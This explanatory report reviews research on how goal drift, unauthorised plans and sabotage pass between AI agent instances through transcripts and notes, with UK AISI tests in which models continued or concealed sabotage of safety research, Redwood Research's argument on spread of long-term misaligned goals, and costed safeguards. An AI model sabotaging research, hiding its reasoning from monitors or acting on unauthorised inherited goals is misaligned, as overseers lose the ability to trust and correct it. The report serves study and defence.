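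When newer models managed the fund from the beginning, they showed almost no drift in 30 steps. Menon and colleagues then gave each newer model the transcript of a 30-step run in which GPT-4o mini, an older and weaker model, had drifted. Each newer model managed the fund for ten more steps. They repeated this with ten random seeds, which varied the stocks and messages.

GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the instructed goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash inherited the drift and generally made it worse. The versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash that reason before answering usually identified the right goal but had trouble pursuing it.

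In a variation, the instructions were to cut emissions for 16 or 32 steps and then switch to profit. GPT-4o mini handled that phase and the next ten steps before another model took over. After the 32-step version, only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero drift within ten steps. Most of the others identified profit as the current goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept the environmental stocks their predecessor had bought. D could similarly find that nobody authorised the move to Calder and still leave B's orders with Calder in place.

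A model's own history can also outweigh its instructions. Menon and colleagues had each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed the system prompt to call for lower emissions without announcing it. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly switched to the new goal, and the GPT and Gemini models switched reliably.

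Successors inherited less drift in a second setting, a hospital queue where the instructions put insured patients first and the pressure was to treat the sickest first. Menon and colleagues measured drift here as the number of pairs of patients in the wrong order, divided by the largest number possible. After taking over from a predecessor under pressure, only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably. They think the main reason may be that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. They used only five seeds in this setting.

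These successors received full transcripts rather than notes. Notes could have a weaker effect, because a transcript gives the successor many examples of the wrong behaviour to imitate, while a note might contain a single line. Notes could also have a stronger effect, because a summary can present a changed goal as settled and omit the pressure that changed it. The successors also date from 2025. GPT-5.1's results suggest that later models may resist drift better, but this experiment cannot establish that.

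### Continuing someone else's sabotage

*Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* covers somewhat newer models and a more serious kind of inheritance. For this paper, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, placed four models in simulated research jobs at AI companies, using 297 scenarios. None of the models sabotaged the research of its own accord.

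For the continuation tests, a separate model produced realistic histories in which an agent had begun to sabotage safety research. UK AISI cut each history off partway and gave it to the model under test as if it were that model's own earlier work. Other models then graded whether the tested model exposed and corrected the sabotage or actively continued it, and people reviewed the grades.

| Model | Actively continued the sabotage |
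|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% |

A low rate can still matter if many instances continue the same work. If each instance had a 7% chance of continuing the sabotage, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 20 would do so would be about 77%.

Mythos Preview was also the most likely to hide what it was doing. When it continued sabotage and the history included reasoning about the sabotage, its private reasoning did not match its visible output 65% of the time. The figure was between 5% and 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and UK AISI does not know why Mythos Preview's was higher.

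UK AISI treats these tests as less direct evidence than its tests of unprompted sabotage, because a model may never encounter such a history in real use. When asked, all four models could reliably distinguish the scenarios from real work, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of April 2026* (2026) reports that, in earlier work, models could barely distinguish the simulated software from UK AISI's real use of a coding agent, so they more likely recognise the tests from the tasks than from the software.

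Like the trading experiment, these tests used transcripts. In summer 2026, researchers working with UK AISI were preparing a test that would also cover summaries, memory files and messages between agents.

### Whether long-term goals spread

B's plan for Calder reached D by accident, since B had no aim that depended on D. A goal might also spread because it gives an agent a reason to pass it on. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* makes this argument. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reasons roughly as follows:

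1. A model that is harmless in testing may occasionally adopt a harmful goal in use, perhaps only in rare situations that the tests did not include.
2. If the goal is to finish the current task, it has no use for other instances once the task ends. If it is ambitious and long-term, it is easier to achieve when other instances pursue it too.
3. Instances share files and other context, so one of them can influence the rest, with or without intending to.
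4. The goals that spread are therefore more likely to be ambitious and long-term, which are also the more dangerous ones.

Redwood Research calls such goals "sticky". It considers this the most plausible way for models to become consistently and dangerously misaligned in the near future. Its example of a trait that spread during use is the period when xAI's Grok often called itself MechaHitler on X. That behaviour was public and easy to notice, so it is weak evidence about goals that an agent would want to hide.

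Redwood Research also thought that dangerous spread was still quite unlikely, because the models of the time were unreliable and poor at stealth and long-term planning. It expects models to improve in all three areas, which would make dangerous spread more likely.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* reports an earlier version of the argument by Alex Mallen and treats the risk as serious, but points out that if an agent stores what it learns as text, people and monitoring software can read the text, notice a worrying change and delete it. This would be harder if the agent learned by changing its weights. A drawback is that text files are much easier to copy than weights.

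Readable notes help most when a harmful goal is obvious from the text. They help less with an instruction like "move remaining brake orders to Calder", because the reader also has to know that nobody at Tern asked for the move. Redwood Research raises the speculative possibility that text could pass on a tendency without any sign that a reader would notice. Readable notes also help only if somebody reads them. In incidents in summer 2026, agents shared notes across separate runs or carried errors through their summaries.

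### Safeguards and what they cost

An operator has several ways to limit what a successor inherits. Some of them have better evidence behind them than others.

| Safeguard | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Restate the original mandate from a trusted source | Large improvements in two studies | Little lost work, but somebody has to keep the mandate up to date |
| Check permission before acting | Forbidden actions nearly disappeared | One more check, and the notes stay wrong |
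| Mark who wrote each note | No direct test in these studies | A little extra text |
| Keep the raw record | Helpful when the writer of the notes reads it | Storage, and more text for the writer to process |
| Review notes before a respawn | No direct test in these studies | Staff time and delay |
| Start clean | KC and Budathoki's runs without history | 26% to 87% more events than with notes |

#### Restating the mandate

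The mandate is what the principal originally asked for, including the limits. When Wang and colleagues repeated the instruction to wait in the first message after compaction in the email experiment, sessions with unauthorised deletions fell from 30 in 100 to 13 in 100.

Sun and colleagues added a full statement of the constraint to 64 damaged handoffs and ran each one twice. Agents recognised the constraint in 99% of runs, up from 6%, and took the forbidden action in none, down from 85%. The statement had four parts: an instruction to stop the action, what was missing, who could supply it, and what to do in the meantime. The instruction to stop mattered most. Without it, agents recognised the constraint in only 41% of runs and took the forbidden action in 7%.

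Storing constraints separately is safer than relying on each summary to include them. Wang and colleagues had a small model read every user message and copy any constraints into a register, which the system attached to each summary. The register held 90% to 95% of the constraints. On two-choice questions testing whether it obeyed them, the main model chose correctly 93% to 96% of the time with the register, compared with about 54% with only the summary. The extra reading took at most 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens of history. Since the small model reads only what users write, B could not add its own plan for Calder to the register.

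Restating the mandate may not be enough, because some of the models that Menon and colleagues tested followed their history even after the system prompt changed. Tern could tell D that the mandate overrides the notes, but none of these studies tested that wording.

Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) go further in *Do Not Restart* and check the successor's whole plan. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an invoice and send the receipt, and a successor takes over after the payment. Their system first uses the original request and trusted records to establish that the payment is complete and the receipt is still due. The successor then proposes a plan, which the system rejects if it would pay the invoice twice or leave out the receipt.

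When GPT-5.4 mini began the tasks and GPT-5.5 took over under this system, average accuracy was 70.8% at about a third of the cost of using GPT-5.5 throughout, which averaged 69.6%. In an audit, the system had identified 62 of 68 outstanding actions. However, it is designed to preserve earlier commitments without evaluating them, so if B had chosen Calder and placed the orders, the system would protect those orders.

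#### Checking permission

An operator can also leave the notes unchanged and check each action. When Sun and colleagues prompted agents to check whether they had authorisation, forbidden actions fell from 85% to under 2%. Giving the agents the result of a permission lookup reduced the figure to zero. But 95% of the handoffs were still damaged, and a later agent that skipped the check would be misled. Tern should therefore both correct the notes and check D's actions.

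#### Marking who wrote what

If each line of the notes reliably showed its source, D could give Ines's instructions more weight than B's guesses. *When Agents Need to Consolidate Memories* (2026) describes a real case in which a second agent reported reading a decision in the shared memory, but the authorship field did not show with certainty who had saved it. The controlling software should fill in the author, because an agent might leave the field blank or get it wrong.

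Knowing who wrote a note does not show that the note is true, so a successor also needs a rule for conflicts between sources. *Memory as Infrastructure* (2026) ranks sources from highest to lowest: live output from running software, facts the agent has just worked out, notes and memory, and what the model learned in training. Under this ranking, a current company register with no entry for the false supplier would outrank B's claim to have checked that supplier.

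KC and Budathoki used a simple form of labelling, telling every successor to treat the notes as historical evidence and to verify them. They had no comparison group without the warning, so they could not measure how much it helped.

#### Keeping the raw record

The results seem to conflict on whether a full record helps. Liu's chains recovered most of their loss when the writer of each note could read the full record. Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file that the agent could open, but scores did not improve, and one model's score on a test of reproducing research fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. This may be because Liu showed the writer the record, while Salle and colleagues left the agent to decide whether to open it. Their agents could also recover most of what they needed from their other files.

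Giving the record directly to the successor saves the most work. In the software repairs, the full log reduced the number of events by 57% to 59%. But it made the successor's first prompt a median of 87,000 characters long, compared with about 10,000 with notes. In the trading simulation, a full transcript also passed on drift. Tern would do better to keep the record outside D's context and have a separate model, which had not worked with B, write D's notes from it. That model could still copy B's mistakes, but the record would also show it Ines's original instructions and the steps B had skipped.

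#### Reviewing notes before a respawn

Before starting D, Jonas could read B's notes and delete anything that Tern had not authorised. At 250 words a minute, notes of 10,000 characters take about seven minutes to read, and a log of 87,000 characters takes almost an hour. Checking the claims takes longer, because he would have to look up the supplier to find that it was false, and ask Ines to learn that the Calder plan was B's own idea.

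Software might do part of the review of notes before a handoff. In Sun and colleagues' study, a panel of five models judged by majority that the constraint had lost its force in 90% of the altered or only partly repaired handoffs and under 2% of the intact ones. Sun and colleagues used the panel to check their own scoring, not to approve notes before a handoff, so the result is only indirect evidence that a review would catch problems in time.

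#### Starting clean

Tern could instead start a new instance without B's notes. This removes B's false claim and its plan for Calder, but also everything useful in them. In Liu's games, GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 1.96 points with no prior information and 3.77 late in a chain of notes. In the software repairs, successors without notes needed 26% to 87% more events than successors with them.

A clean start can also cause new mistakes. Deng and colleagues point out that an agent that restarts a half-finished job may pay an invoice its predecessor already paid. A new instance also inherits the effects of B's actions, such as brake orders that Calder has accepted.

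For routine purchasing, Tern could discard B's notes and give the new instance Ines's current instructions and the payment company's list of paid and unpaid invoices, neither of which B wrote. The new instance would know what it may do and which invoices have been paid, but it would have to relearn which suppliers deliver late.
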